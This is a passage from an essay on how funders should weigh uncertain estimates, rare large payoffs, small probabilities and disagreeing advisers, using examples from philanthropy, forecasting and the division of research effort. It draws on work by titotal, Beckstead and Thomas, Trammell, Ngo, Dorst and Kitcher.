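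The two kinds of grant may also need different priors. The weight an estimate deserves depends on the ratio between the spread of errors and the spread of true values. If speculative grants have errors three times as large but true values three times as varied, their estimates deserve as much weight as those for the other grants. People who favour long shots usually believe something like this, but titotal assumed it was false in the simulation.

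A funder should also avoid correcting the same error twice. GiveWell multiplies the estimated benefits of deworming by 0.13 because the estimates rest largely on follow-ups to a single experiment. titotal thinks that adding a full correction for the optimizer's curse would partly repeat that adjustment. GiveWell makes no explicit correction for the curse and relies on close scrutiny to limit it. titotal doubts that this is enough, since two programmes can pass the same scrutiny and still differ greatly in how uncertain they are.

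### Rare hits and rare blunders

The formula assumes bell curves, where very large values almost never occur. Payoffs may instead be heavy-tailed, meaning that a few grants do far more good than the rest. Suppose 99% of grants cluster around 0.9, with a standard deviation of about 0.4, and 1% are hits worth 10. The overall mean and standard deviation are still 1. But if the funder estimates a grant at 10, with an error of 3, the corrected value is 5.4, compared with 1.9 under the bell curve, because a grant with an estimate that high has a nearly even chance of being a hit.

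With heavy tails, an estimate needs less correction than under the bell curve only if it is extreme. An estimate of 5 with the same error falls to 1.05, compared with 1.4 under the bell curve, because it is more likely to come from an ordinary grant that was overestimated than from a hit that was underestimated.

Errors can be heavy-tailed too. Suppose true values again follow the bell curve, and 95% of estimates have an error of 1, while the other 5% contain a blunder, such as a misplaced decimal point or a false assumption, that raises the error to 30. An estimate of 5 then has a corrected value of about 2.8, but an estimate of 10 has a corrected value of only 1.0, because the higher estimate is almost certainly a blunder. A comment on *The optimizer's curse and wrong-way reductions* cites a 2012 paper by Denrell and Liu on the same effect, in which the top performers aren't the most impressive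 because extreme performance is a sign of unreliability. The commenter worried that this applies to comparisons between causes, such as AI safety research and cash transfers.

An astonishing estimate may point to a hit or to a mistake, and the funder has to judge which is more common in its field. A reader's comment on *The best cause will disappoint you* quotes an essay with one rule of thumb, which is to give a shaky argument that one cause is 100,000 times as promising as another no more weight than a shaky argument that it is 10 times as promising. This guards against mistakes but would also make the funder miss a real hit. The funder usually does better to find and check the two or three assumptions that produce most of the number.

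### Why a weak grant can deserve a test

Wide uncertainty lowered the speculative grant's corrected value, but it can make testing that grant more valuable. In the first worked example, the corrected value of 1.4 is an average, and the true value still has a standard deviation of about 0.95 around it. There is therefore roughly a one-in-three chance that the grant is worth more than the 1.8 the funder expects from the alternative.

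If a free test revealed the speculative grant's true value, the funder could switch whenever that value was higher than 1.8, which would raise its expected return from 1.8 to about 2.0 per dollar. With a budget of $10 million and constant returns, it could pay up to about $1 million for the test. A less accurate test that gave a fresh estimate with an error of 1 would be worth about half as much. But if the figure of 1.4 had come from a firm estimate, with an error of 0.5, even the perfect test would be worth only about a fifth of the $1 million, because its result would rarely be surprising.

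A funder can therefore turn down a project's request for $10 million and offer $200,000 to study it without contradicting itself, because uncertainty about the payoff is a reason to pay for the study but not for the full project.

Heavy tails also affect how to test ideas. With two possible payoffs, ten underpowered pilots could be worth less than one adequately powered pilot. But *A/B Testing* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2018), a study of how to divide limited experimental resources among new ideas, found that a few large, accurate tests are best only if most of the gains come from typical ideas. If most come from rare and very large successes, it is better to try more ideas with smaller tests, because even a small test can detect an enormous effect.

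The winner's curse also applies to trial results. The economist Isaiah Andrews, quoted in SciTechDaily, warns that a programme chosen for its good trial results will tend to disappoint when someone runs it again. A funder that pays for ten pilots and expands the best one should adjust that pilot's result downward before deciding how much to spend.

### Hits-based giving

Coefficient Giving accepts a high rate of failure because it expects a few successes to account for much of the good it does. It calls this hits-based giving and supports it with historical examples. The Rockefeller Foundation backed the agricultural research behind the Green Revolution, which gets credit for saving about a billion people from starvation. Katharine McCormick paid for research that led to the contraceptive pill, and the March of Dimes funded Jonas Salk's polio vaccine despite scientific scepticism. Coefficient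 Giving argues that a portfolio with one success like these would probably do well even if most of its other grants failed. It also expects unusual ideas to be short of money, since ideas with strong evidence and broad support have probably found funders already.

The examples show that hits exist but not how often they happen. People remember these grants because they worked, so the list of famous successes would be the same however many similar bets failed. Suppose each of the three did as much good as 200 ordinary grants of the same size. If they were the only successes among 300 similar bets, the bets did twice as much good on average as ordinary grants, but if there were 3,000 bets, they did a fifth as much.

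It is also unclear whether the funders thought the projects they backed were unlikely to succeed. *High-risk high-reward philanthropy*, an essay in favour of the approach, concedes that its author found no record of McCormick calling her grants low-probability bets. A success that the funder expected is not evidence for funding projects one expects to fail. The essay gives a better example, the Guerrilla Foundation, which supported the climate protest group Extinction Rebellion in 2018 and wrote that it could not forecast the group's impact.

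The essay relies mainly on a comparison with venture capital. In the most successful funds, about 20% of deals produced 90% of the returns, and these funds lost money on more of their investments than some mediocre funds did. Their biggest wins returned around 70 times the investment, compared with 20 times for average funds. But these figures group funds by their results, so a fund that took the same risks and found no big winner would be in a lower group. The figures therefore can't show what return a new fund should expect from taking more risk. The essay also warns that a funder who can't pick the best opportunities may do less good this way.

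Evidence is more useful when the projects are chosen for some reason other than their success. The essay describes a 2018 study in which the research group Rethink Priorities compared seven vaccine research programmes with the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bed nets. Three of the programmes looked better than the nets, but only about twice as cost-effective if 60% of people were vaccinated. The smallpox programme was up to 30 times better if it led to eradication. The other four looked considerably worse than the nets, and the Ebola vaccine was 40 times less cost-effective. So in this field, the reliable option was competitive with most of the hits.

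Coefficient Giving suspects that its models and intuitions are too optimistic more often than too pessimistic, and treats this as a practical reason to prefer lower-risk grants in some cases. Its staff also forecast the odds of success and track the results. For a grant aimed at an unlikely scenario, they can check their forecasts about the early steps, but they can't check the estimated payoff unless the scenario happens.

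### Payoffs that can be negative

A failed grant may also do harm. A reader of *High-risk high-reward philanthropy* objected to comparing philanthropy with prospecting for gold, because nobody can find a negative amount of gold, whereas a grant can publicise dangerous knowledge or intensify competition between AI companies. The comparison with venture capital has the same flaw, because shareholders can lose no more than they invested, however much damage the company does to other people.

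Work on an unlikely scenario may do harm if the scenario doesn't happen. The foundation's rice had an expected value of 400 families, compared with 270 for more irrigation. Suppose the rice grows poorly in a dry valley, and 200 families who adopt it would lose their harvest there. At a 90% chance of a dry valley, the expected loss is 180 families, which cuts the value of the rice to 220 and makes irrigation the better grant. Because the dry valley is nine times as likely as the alternative, each family harmed in it offsets nine helped in the unlikely scenario. The rice is the better choice only if fewer than about 144 families would lose their harvest, and it is worse than doing nothing if more than about 444 would.

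Coefficient Giving approximates a full calculation by looking at the best and worst plausible cases and asking whether the worst is acceptable. This check is useful for catching disasters, but a loss of 200 harvests might easily pass it, so the funder also has to ask what the grant does in the future it expects.

Sometimes a grant that would help in one unlikely scenario would do as much harm in an opposite scenario that is about as likely. Suppose the valley could flood from its eastern river or from its western one. An embankment would save 4,000 families from an eastern flood, but in a western flood it would trap the water and ruin another 4,000. If the foundation gives each flood a 5% chance, the embankment has an expected value of zero. If the chances are 6% for the eastern flood and 4% for the western, the expected benefit is 80 families, whereas counting only the eastern flood would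 give 240. An error of one percentage point in each estimate could erase that benefit.

When payoffs nearly cancel like this, information is worth more than construction. If a survey could establish which river would flood, the foundation could build the embankment on the right side and expect to save 400 families. But a critic shouldn't dismiss a grant just because they can imagine an opposite scenario. There is no obvious scenario in which flood-tolerant rice does 4,000 families' worth of harm, and an invented one should get only as much credence as the evidence supports.

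### How small a probability is too small?

If a larger payoff can always make up for a lower probability, a funder may give everything to the most far-fetched proposal it receives. Philosophers illustrate this problem with Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger asks for your wallet and promises you an enormous benefit in return. You think he is almost certainly lying, but however small the chance that he isn't, he can promise a benefit large enough that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value.

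The correction for rough estimates handles many practical cases of this problem. If someone tells the funder in the first worked example that a grant is worth 1,000 per dollar, and the error on that figure is also 1,000, the correction gives the estimate a weight of about one in a million, and the corrected value is 1.001. Raising the claim and the error together brings the corrected value closer to 1. However, the correction relies on a prior in which vast payoffs are extremely rare, and it doesn't help someone who has considered all the evidence and still finds a tiny probability of a vast payoff.

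In *In defense of fanaticism*, Wilkinson (2020) imagines a donor with $2,000, which could either save one person from malaria for certain or pay for physics research with a minute chance of making infinitely many blissful lives possible in the distant future. He argues that the donor should take the gamble, and he defends "fanaticism", the view that a tiny probability of a large enough finite benefit is always better than a certain modest one.

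*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows why this view is hard to avoid. A dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket worth ten years with a 99.9% chance of working, then keeps offering trades that each multiply the years by ten and the chance of working by 0.999. Each trade looks excellent, but after 50,000 of them the ticket has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and the person dies that night.

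There are three possible responses, and Beckstead and Thomas think each has a serious drawback. The first is to accept every trade, which they call recklessness. The second is to be timid, and at some point refuse a slight extra risk no matter how much larger the prize becomes. The third is to deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

People usually justify timidity, which may sound like common sense, by putting an upper limit on how much value there can be. The importance of helping people here could then depend on how much good has already happened elsewhere. If enough people had flourished in remote galaxies, improving the lives of hundreds of millions of people now in extreme poverty would have only trivial value. Wilkinson makes a similar objection about events in ancient Egypt.

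Another proposal, from Monton's *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), is to treat very small probabilities as zero. Beckstead and Thomas reply that the effect of this rule depends on how one divides up the outcomes. An even chance of ten happy years is well above any threshold, but those years could go in countless slightly different ways, each extremely improbable. They suggest ignoring only the extreme ends of the range of outcomes, which avoids this problem but is still timid.

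Recklessness also has consequences that few people accept. It conflicts with some very plausible principles about when one gamble is better than another, and it ranks any chance of an infinite payoff above any guaranteed finite one. Wilkinson responds to the charge that his view is absurd by pointing out that people have poor intuitions about small probabilities. In one study, many people thought an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk. This finding is a good reason to distrust rounding 1% down to zero, but a weaker reason to trust calculations about probabilities of one in 10²¹.

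A funder considering a 5% scenario doesn't have to settle this dispute, because 5% is far above any probability that a sensible person would ignore. A surgeon who ignored a 5% chance of killing the patient would be negligent. To beat work on the 95% scenario, a grant has to do more than 19 times as much good if the 5% scenario happens as the alternative would do if the 95% scenario happens. That is a claim about a finite payoff, which evidence can support or refute.

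The credence itself may be unreliable. titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, describes a survey in which AI experts' estimates of the chance of human extinction within five years ranged from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* concludes that governments shouldn't rely on such forecasts. But doubt about a 5% credence rarely makes it tiny. A funder that thinks the true figure is equally likely to be 5% or zero has a credence of 2.5%, and should halve its estimate of the grant's value.

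A small grant may have very little chance of changing the outcome, even if the scenario isn't far-fetched. If it would cut the risk of a catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points in a scenario with a 5% chance of happening, its chance of preventing the catastrophe is five in a million. People disagree about how to treat odds this small. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* accepts that wearing a seatbelt for a single journey isn't fanatical, but denies that this justifies arbitrary sacrifices for a one-in-a-million chance of a very large payoff.

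Rejecting the grant on those grounds would be odd if it were part of a larger effort. A thousand similar grants would cut the risk in that scenario by 10 percentage points if returns didn't diminish, but a funder that ignored small probabilities one grant at a time would refuse them all. A better test is whether the whole programme, at a size someone might fund, would have an appreciable chance of success. If even the whole programme would have only one chance in a billion, the funder does face the philosophers' problem.

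## Whose probabilities should the funder use?

Suppose the foundation's 10% credence in a wet valley comes from its climate analyst. She has built a rainfall model and thinks the chance is 30%, while most hydrologists who know the region put it at 5%. She can't find a mistake in her model, but she knows that the hydrologists have more experience and that models like hers often fail. So when the board asks how it should bet, she answers 10%.

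The 30% is her inside view, what she believes from her own reasoning before she adjusts for others' disagreement. The 10% is her all-things-considered credence, which includes that adjustment. At 10% the rice is a better grant than more irrigation, but at the hydrologists' 5% it would be worth only 200 families, compared with 285 for irrigation.

A funder deciding where to put its money should normally use an all-things-considered credence, because the hydrologists' doubts are evidence too. The inside view is more useful to other people. If the analyst told the hydrologists only her all-things-considered 10%, they would mostly be hearing their own opinion back. She also needs her inside view to interpret new evidence, because she knows what it depends on. *Dangers of deference* (2022) points out that a borrowed opinion lacks the detail that produced it. If the foundation had copied the hydrologists'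 5% and the valley then had a very wet winter, it wouldn't know whether they had expected wet winters all along.

### Why should people who disagree move closer together?

Suppose two hydrologists have the same data and equally good track records, and one puts the chance of a wet valley at 4% and the other at 8%. An outsider who knew only this would choose 6%. The first hydrologist knows her colleague is as reliable as she is, so it's hard to see why she should stay at 4% just because the estimate is hers. Averaging also reduces random error. If four forecasters make independent errors of the same typical size, the typical error of their average is half as large.

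In 1976, Robert Aumann proved a stronger result, the agreement theorem. It applies to two people who start with the same probabilities and update them on evidence using Bayes' rule. If both facts are common knowledge (each person knows them, knows that the other knows them, and so on), it can't also be common knowledge that one person gives an event a higher probability than the other does.

The theorem doesn't require them to share their evidence. Suppose two forecasters give a wet valley a 10% chance, or odds of one to nine, and each then studies a separate set of rainfall records. Both know that each set will either triple the odds or divide them by three, independently of the other. The first forecaster's records triple the odds, taking her to 25%, and the second's divide them by three, taking him to 3.6%. Once they announce these figures, each can work out what the other found. The two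 findings cancel out, so both return to 10% rather than moving to the midpoint of their announcements.

Real people rarely meet the theorem's conditions. Trammell explains in *Ingroup Deference* that a public disagreement can't persist only because people have different information. They must also have started from different probabilities or made errors in reasoning, or at least suspect each other of this. He applies the point to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has warned for decades that AI could destroy humanity, and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, who thinks this much less likely. Under the theorem's assumptions, Zuckerberg wouldn't need to study Yudkowsky's arguments. He would raise his estimate of the risk just because Yudkowsky's was high, and Yudkowsky would lower his because Zuckerberg's was low. So their disagreement can't be explained just by Zuckerberg having spent less time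 on the arguments, which some peopleite as a reason they can safely side with Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky's warnings are evidence of danger, but the fact that they haven't persuaded Zuckerberg is evidence against it.

Trammell doesn't think anyone knows how to settle the part of a disagreement that comes from different starting points, but a funder can still learn from the part that comes from information. In his example, half of a population are sceptics who start with a credence of 1/3 in some claim, and half are enthusiasts who start at 1/2. A researcher investigates the claim and ends up at 1/2. Her research had a 10% chance of justifying a rise of 1/6, a 10% chance of justifying an equal fall, and an 80% chance of showing nothing. Most people can't tell whether she is a sceptic who found something or an enthusiast who found nothing. The second possibility is eight times as likely, so they raise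 their own credence by only 1/54. Someone who knows she began as a sceptic should raise theirs by the full 1/6, while someone who knows she began as an enthusiast shouldn't change theirs.

A funder can therefore learn from asking people who believe in an unlikely scenario what they used to think. Trammell does this for the effective altruism movement. He gives its members' credences slightly more weight than other people's on whether AI threatens humanity, because research changed some members' minds, although many were worried before they did any. He gives them much more weight on whether AI will cause explosive economic growth, because he believes many began with ordinary expectations and changed their minds after a lot of research. He gives them less weight on polyamory, where he thinks their unusual views reflect the kind of people who join.

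Trammell sees a difficulty with the growth example. Investors could profit from finding out why some people expect explosive growth, so a lack of information may not explain why most investors still don't expect it. A change of mind is also weak evidence if research didn't cause it. An adviser who started to believe in a scenario after joining a group of believers may just have adopted the group's opinion.

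### The $180 mistake

A funder can choose the right people to listen to and still combine their views badly. In a comment on *Ingroup Deference*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that defying a consensus makes you more likely to be wrong but also makes your work more valuable if you are right. Suppose you think a new plan has a 90% chance of working and would earn $1,000 if it worked, while experts think it has a 10% chance and would earn $100. You give the two views equal weight.

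If you average the chances and the payoffs separately, you get a 50% chance of earning $550, which is worth $275. But the plan is worth $900 on your view and $10 on the experts' view, and the average of those is $455.

The gap of $180 is the covariance of the chance and the payoff, a measure of how far the two rise and fall together from one view to the other. In general,

average of (chance × payoff) = average chance × average payoff + covariance

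Your chance is 0.4 above the average chance, and your payoff is $450 above the average payoff. The experts' figures are below the averages by the same amounts. Multiplying the differences gives 0.4 × $450 = $180 for you and (−0.4) × (−$450) = $180 for them. The covariance is the average of these two products, which is $180. Averaging the chances and payoffs separately leaves out this amount.

The mistake can also make a plan look too good. Ngo (2022), in *Making decisions using multiple worldviews*, imagines someone thinking of applying to MIT. On one view they will probably get in and regret going, and on the other they will probably be rejected but would have been happy there. Say the first view gives a 90% chance of admission and a payoff of −50, and the second gives a 10% chance and a payoff of 150. Averaging the probabilities and payoffs separately gives a 50% chance of gaining 50, worth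 25. But applying is worth −45 on the first view and 15 on the second, so the correct average is −15, and 25 is higher than the value on either view.

Ngo concluded that people should very rarely use all-things-considered probabilities to make decisions. Trammell replied that ordinary probabilities can already account for a correlation between the chance of success and the payoff. Suppose something sticking out of the ground might be a treasure chest or a boulder, and a chest would be easier to dig up. You multiply the chance that it's a chest by the chance of digging it up if it is, and then by the value of the treasure. All three figures can be all-things-considered estimates.

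The same method works for the $1,000 plan. Suppose your view and the experts' view are equally likely to be right. The plan is nine times as likely to work if you are right, so if it works, there is a 90% chance that your view was right. The expected payoff given success is therefore 0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 100, or $910. Multiplying by the 50% chance of success gives $455. The all-things-considered credence of 50% was correct, and the mistake was to multiply it by $550 instead of $910. The example shows that a funder shouldn't ask its advisers only for a credence and then estimate the payoff separately, but it doesn't show that a funder should avoid all-things-considered credences.

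The $455 figure assumes that whoever is right about the chance is also right about the payoff. If the two disagreements were independent, one side could be right about the chance and the other about the payoff. The four possible combinations, worth $900, $90, $100 and $10, would then be equally likely and average $275. The funder therefore has to ask why the views differ. If an adviser expects more floods and also expects the rice to save more harvests because the floods will be severe, both figures come from one belief and should be kept together. If the higher payoff comes from unrelated optimism about how many farmers will plant the rice, the two figures should be treated separately.

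Defying a consensus also doesn't always raise the payoff. Another reader of Trammell's post gave the example of a pilot who tries a landing method that 99% of pilots consider unreasonable. The pilot may gain little if it works and could kill everyone on board if it doesn't.

Averaging expected values also gives a lot of influence to whoever expects the largest payoff. Your view contributes $450 of the $455 average. A $300 plan would be worth funding only if you gave your own view at least about a third of the weight. An adviser who overstates the payoff tenfold shifts the average far more than one who understates it tenfold, so a funder should correct rough payoff estimates before averaging them.

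### Combining policies instead of credences

When people's views are too different to merge, Ngo would combine the policies they recommend instead of their credences. A worldview, in his sense, can be anything from a scientific theory to one person's outlook. The funder first judges how useful advice based on each worldview is likely to be. It then works out what someone who held each worldview would do and which decisions would matter most to them, and looks for a compromise. Ngo compares this to a parliament in which each worldview has a delegate, with more votes going to the worldviews the funder trusts more. In the MIT example, he expects both delegates to advise against putting much effort into the application, so the compromise would be to put little effort into it.

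The simplest compromise on a budget is to give each worldview a share. If the foundation trusts its analyst and the hydrologists equally, it could let each side direct half of a $10 million budget. Because returns diminish, each side would lose less than half of the good it expected from directing the whole budget. With square-root returns, half the money does 71% as much good as all of it. This is the portfolio argument, with the money divided among advisers instead of scenarios.

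Ngo's approach doesn't need a common unit, which makes it useful if one adviser wants to change a society's culture and another wants to fund technical research. Coefficient Giving divides money among moral worldviews for a similar reason. The approach also stops an adviser who promises an enormous payoff from taking the whole budget, which could happen if the funder averaged expected values.

The parliament is less helpful when the choice is a single grant and everyone measures success the same way. If the $1,000 plan costs $300, you expect a net gain of $600 and the experts expect a net loss of $290. With equal votes, the parliament is tied. It could break the tie by weighing how much each side has at stake, but that gives an average net gain of $155, which the funder could have found by averaging the expected values to get $455 and subtracting the cost.

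Ngo acknowledges that there may be no compromise if one delegate insists on going left and the other on going right, though he thinks most real decisions offer more than two options. He also raises a more serious objection. Delegates would have to understand each other well to strike good bargains, but the approach is meant for people who can't reconcile the worldviews. He replies that people find negotiation intuitive and can manage a simple version of it. But a compromise also leaves the disagreement unexplained. If the analyst and the hydrologists disagree mainly about how the ocean will warm, the foundation may do better to spend a week on that question than to split its budget.

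### How much weight does each adviser deserve?

The funder still has to decide how much influence each person should have. In 2022 this became a dispute about Yudkowsky, who had publicly said that misaligned AI was almost certain to kill everyone. Garfinkel (2022), in *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates*, accepted that people who haven't yet thought much about the subject can reasonably defer to experts, but warned them against deferring too much to Yudkowsky, whose forecasting record he called mixed at best. For instance, Yudkowsky had wrongly predicted that his team would be able to build human-level AI before 2010.

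Ngo thinks forecasts are only an indirect guide to the quality of someone's advice. Correcting an adviser's overconfidence may not change which option they rank first, so he would give more credit for predictions that were novel and roughly right than for precise probabilities. Someone who disbelieves every extreme claim will usually be right, but may miss the few opportunities that matter most.

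However, advice is harder to score than forecasts. An adviser may have made dozens of predictions that a funder can check, but the funder will have followed only some of their advice and can't see what would have happened otherwise. The weights also make a large difference. If the foundation lowers an adviser's weight from 50% to 30%, $2 million of a $10 million budget goes elsewhere. A funder that divides money by policy therefore still has to judge its advisers, and will usually have to rely on their forecasts to do so.

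Some decisions also depend on the exact credence. For example, a grant that would prevent a pandemic from causing human extinction keeps half its long-term value if there is a 50% chance that AI will soon kill everyone anyway, but only one ten-thousandth if the chance is 99.99%. A funder that moved from the first credence to the second should think the grant 5,000 times less valuable.

Much smaller differences can matter when a choice is close, as it is between the rice and irrigation, or when a grant could either prevent a war or provoke one.

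### Letting someone else decide

A funder can also test its trust in an adviser by asking whether it would let that person make the decision for it, based on the funder's values. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) proposes a definition of deference based on this test, in which a funder defers to an adviser if, for any decision it might face, it would prefer to use the adviser's probabilities instead of its own.

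Deference can't simply be defined as adopting an expert's credences once you learn them, because sensible experts are often modest, meaning that they aren't sure their own credences are the ones to trust. When you learn which credences are the expert's, you learn something that a modest expert doesn't know, so you can't copy all of them.

Some philosophers have proposed adopting the credences that the expert would have if she also learned that her forecast was the expert's, but that rule is too weak. Suppose a forecaster always gives an 80% chance to the wrong scenario, so that when she favours a dry valley, a wet one is coming. If you know this, you can infer from her forecast exactly what will happen, and so could she if she learned that it was the expert's forecast. You therefore satisfy the rule, but you would never let her place a bet for you, because she would bet on the wrong scenario.

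Dorst and colleagues show that their definition is equivalent to a condition they call Total Trust, which applies to estimates of any quantity, such as the number of harvests a grant will save. If you learned that the expert's estimate was at least some number, your own estimate should be at least that number too.

Trusting the expert on every yes-or-no question isn't enough. Dorst and colleagues prove this with an example that has three possible outcomes, which could represent three scenarios for a grant.

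| | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 | Expected value of the grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good the grant does | 29 | −3 | −13 | |
| Funder's credences | 17% | 56% | 27% | −0.26 |
| Expert's credences if scenario 1 is coming | 45% | 10% | 45% | 6.9 |
| Expert's credences if scenario 2 is coming | 15% | 70% | 15% | 0.3 |
| Expert's credences if scenario 3 is coming | 30% | 10% | 60% | 0.6 |

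If this funder learned that the expert was at least 60% confident in a claim, it would be at least 60% confident too, and the same holds for any other percentage. But the expert would approve the grant in all three scenarios, and the funder expects the grant to do slightly more harm than good. So a funder may respect an adviser's probabilities and still have reason not to let the adviser choose its grants.

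Dorst and colleagues also prove that you should be willing to let an expert make any decision for you exactly when you expect their estimates to be more accurate than yours on every reasonable measure of accuracy. This narrows the gap that Ngo sees between good predictions and good advice. The person who disbelieves every extreme claim is usually right, but the rate of correct predictions is only one measure of accuracy, and they may estimate rare, large payoffs badly.

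Few advisers deserve that much trust on every subject. You might defer to a weather forecaster about tomorrow's weather but not about whether to throw out last week's bananas. Dorst and colleagues call this local deference, and define it as letting the expert make any decision whose outcome depends only on a given question. The outcome of the rice grant depends on both the rain and the rice, so the foundation might defer to a hydrologist about the rain and to the breeder about the rice without letting either decide on the grant. It can multiply the hydrologist's probability of a flood by the breeder's estimate of the payoff, but it has to check that they mean the same kind of flood. If the hydrologist's 10% includes mild floods that ordinary rice would survive, and the breeder's figure of 4,000 families applies only to severe ones, the product will be too high.

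How much a funder should defer also depends on what they know. *Deference Culture in EA*, an essay about the effective altruism movement, argues that people should defer less as they learn more about a field. A well-informed donor might still give everything to an expert-managed fund, but might also spot a project that large grantmakers have missed.

### Double counting

Suppose two advisers started at 10% and both now think there is a 25% chance of a wet valley. If each studied separate, independent records that tripled the odds, the combined evidence multiplies the odds by nine, from 1:9 to 1:1, so the foundation's credence should be 50%. If both read the same records, the second adviser adds no evidence, and the credence should be 25%. Averaging gives 25% in both cases, so it leaves out evidence when the records are independent. Multiplying the odds would count the same evidence twice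 if the advisers shared records. The foundation can't tell from the two credences alone which method to use.

Advisers may also have adjusted their estimates towards each other's before the funder asks for them. Suppose one adviser's inside view is 40% and another's is 10%. The second hears the first's opinion, splits the difference and reports 25%. If the funder then averages the two reports, it gets 32.5%, which gives three-quarters of the weight to the first adviser, whereas the average of their inside views is 25%. The second adviser was right to take the first's opinion into account, but the funder then counted that opinion again.

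A large funder can cause this problem itself. Suppose a funder has an inside view of 40% and asks five charities it supports for their opinions. Each charity had an inside view of 10%, but after years of reading the funder's strategy papers and worrying about their next grant, they have moved halfway towards the funder's view and report 25%. The six reported figures average 27.5%, while the six inside views average 15%. The funder thinks its own view has a sixth of the weight in the reported average, but it actually has 58%.

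If other funders treat this 27.5% as new evidence, they count the same opinion again. Ngo worries about cycles in which everyone defers to opinions that others formed by deferring. Researchers have used simulations to study how fields can herd in this way. Ngo thinks people should talk less about all-things-considered credences and more about their own worldviews. A funder can get much of the same benefit by asking for both figures and keeping them separate.

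### From separate opinions to a decision

The foundation should ask for each adviser's inside view before showing them anyone else's view, including the foundation's. It should also ask what evidence they used, whether they have changed their minds, and whose opinions had already influenced them. A single opinion can affect how a lot of money is spent. For example, one favourable review led Open Philanthropy to enlarge its grant to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation.

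Each adviser should estimate both a probability and a payoff, and the foundation should multiply the two before averaging across advisers. Suppose three advisers consider the rice and agree that more irrigation would save 300 families if the valley dries out.

| Adviser | Chance of a wet valley | Families the rice saves if it's wet | Expected families, rice | Expected families, irrigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
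| A | 20% | 4,000 | 800 | 240 |
| B | 2% | 500 | 10 | 294 |
| C | 5% | 1,500 | 75 | 285 |
| Average | 9% | 2,000 | 295 | 273 |

If the foundation multiplied the advisers' average chance of floods by their average payoff, it would value the rice at 180 families and choose irrigation. If it instead multiplied each adviser's chance by that adviser's payoff and then averaged the results, it would value the rice at 295 families, slightly more than irrigation. The higher figure is right if A expects both more floods and worse ones, but the answer is closer to 180 if A's high payoff is unrelated to A's high chance of floods.

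Now suppose C mentions having read B's forecast before making their own. C's notes from before then gave a 10% chance and a payoff of 2,500 families, giving expected values of 250 for the rice and 270 for irrigation. If the foundation uses these figures instead, the averages become about 353 for the rice and 268 for irrigation. The foundation can still use B's forecast, but it should count it only once.

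Most of the rice's value still comes from adviser A's figures. With C's original figures, the rice is the better choice as long as A gets at least 21% of the weight. If the foundation isn't sure that A deserves that much, it should look into A's reasons before refining the averages. If A's estimate of 4,000 families depends on how the rice performs under water, a small field trial may settle the matter more cheaply than another round of advice.

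## Does a research field do better when some money backs unpopular ideas?

A foundation can decide to spend a tenth of its budget on floods, but nobody divides up the money and effort of a whole research field, because its many funders and researchers choose separately. If each sensibly picks the most promising idea, they may all pick the same one and leave the alternatives without money or researchers.

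Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, uses chemistry in the 1780s to illustrate the problem. Antoine Lavoisier's account of burning was then replacing the older phlogiston theory. Suppose that one morning the evidence favours phlogiston by 51% to 49%, and an experiment at noon reverses the figures. If every chemist works on the better-supported theory, they all switch at noon. Kitcher thinks that someone directing the chemists would prefer to have a few working on each theory, even if all the chemists agreed about which was more probable.

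*A Unified Model of the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2014) describes two rival theories about the structure of DNA, only one of which can succeed. One has a 70% chance of success and the other has a 30% chance. If every researcher works on the likelier theory, there is a 30% chance that the field never finds the structure, however many people it employs.

### When does splitting up pay?

Moving people to the rival theory also slows work on the favourite. To compare the two effects, Kitcher uses what philosophers now call success functions, which give the chance that an approach succeeds with a given number of people. In one version, n researchers succeed with probability

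p(1 − e^(−kn))

where p is the chance of success with unlimited effort and k measures how quickly effort pays off. Each extra researcher adds less than the one before. If the field has N researchers, the best number to put on the favourite is

n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂)/2k

or everyone, if the formula gives more than N. This is the single funder's allocation rule with researchers in place of dollars. The results for 100 researchers and odds of 70 to 30 depend heavily on k.

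| k | Researchers needed to reach half an approach's potential | Best split | Chance of success with the best split | Chance with everyone on the favourite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 139 | 100–0 | 27.5% | 27.5% |
| 0.01 | 69 | 92–8 | 44.4% | 44.2% |
| 0.05 | 14 | 58–42 | 92.5% | 69.5% |

Splitting the field achieves little or nothing when progress is slow, because there is enough useful work on the favourite for every researcher. If progress is quick, the favourite soon has more people than it needs, so the rival should get 42% of the researchers despite having only a 30% chance.

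The large gain in the bottom row also depends on the approaches being mutually exclusive. If they were independent, both could succeed, and in that case the rival's success would add nothing. The best split would be 67 to 33, and the chance that at least one approach worked would rise only from 69.5% to 75.4%. A field therefore has more to gain from covering rival scenarios, such as wet and dry futures for a valley, than from covering rival methods with the same odds, such as two ways of breeding rice, which usually don't exclude each other.

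### Believing an idea and pursuing it

A researcher can believe one theory and work on another. Kitcher accepts this distinction between belief and pursuit but doesn't think it solves the problem by itself. A researcher who wants only to hold true beliefs has good reason to work on the theory most likely to be true. Working on a less likely one starts to make sense when she wants the whole field to find the truth and considers what everyone else is working on.

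Kitcher's example is continental drift. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have shown that moving the continents would take impossibly large forces. Alexander du Toit and a few other geologists kept developing the theory anyway. Kitcher thinks geology was better off for their work, even if the evidence at the time made drift implausible.

One objection is that researchers facing odds of 51 to 49 should suspend judgement and investigate both theories. This seems right for a near tie, but most geologists in 1930 weren't undecided about drift, and the field still benefited from having someone work on it. Suspending judgement also doesn't determine how many people should work on each theory, because that depends partly on the success functions. A curious researcher might choose a neglected theory because it has more left to discover, but she would then be taking account of other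 people's choices, as Kitcher recommends.

Sometimes a field doesn't have to divide its resources between rival theories. An experiment that can distinguish Lavoisier's theory from the phlogiston theory is useful to supporters of both. But a geologist looking for evidence that volcanoes killed the dinosaurs may have to dig in different places from one looking for signs of a meteor.

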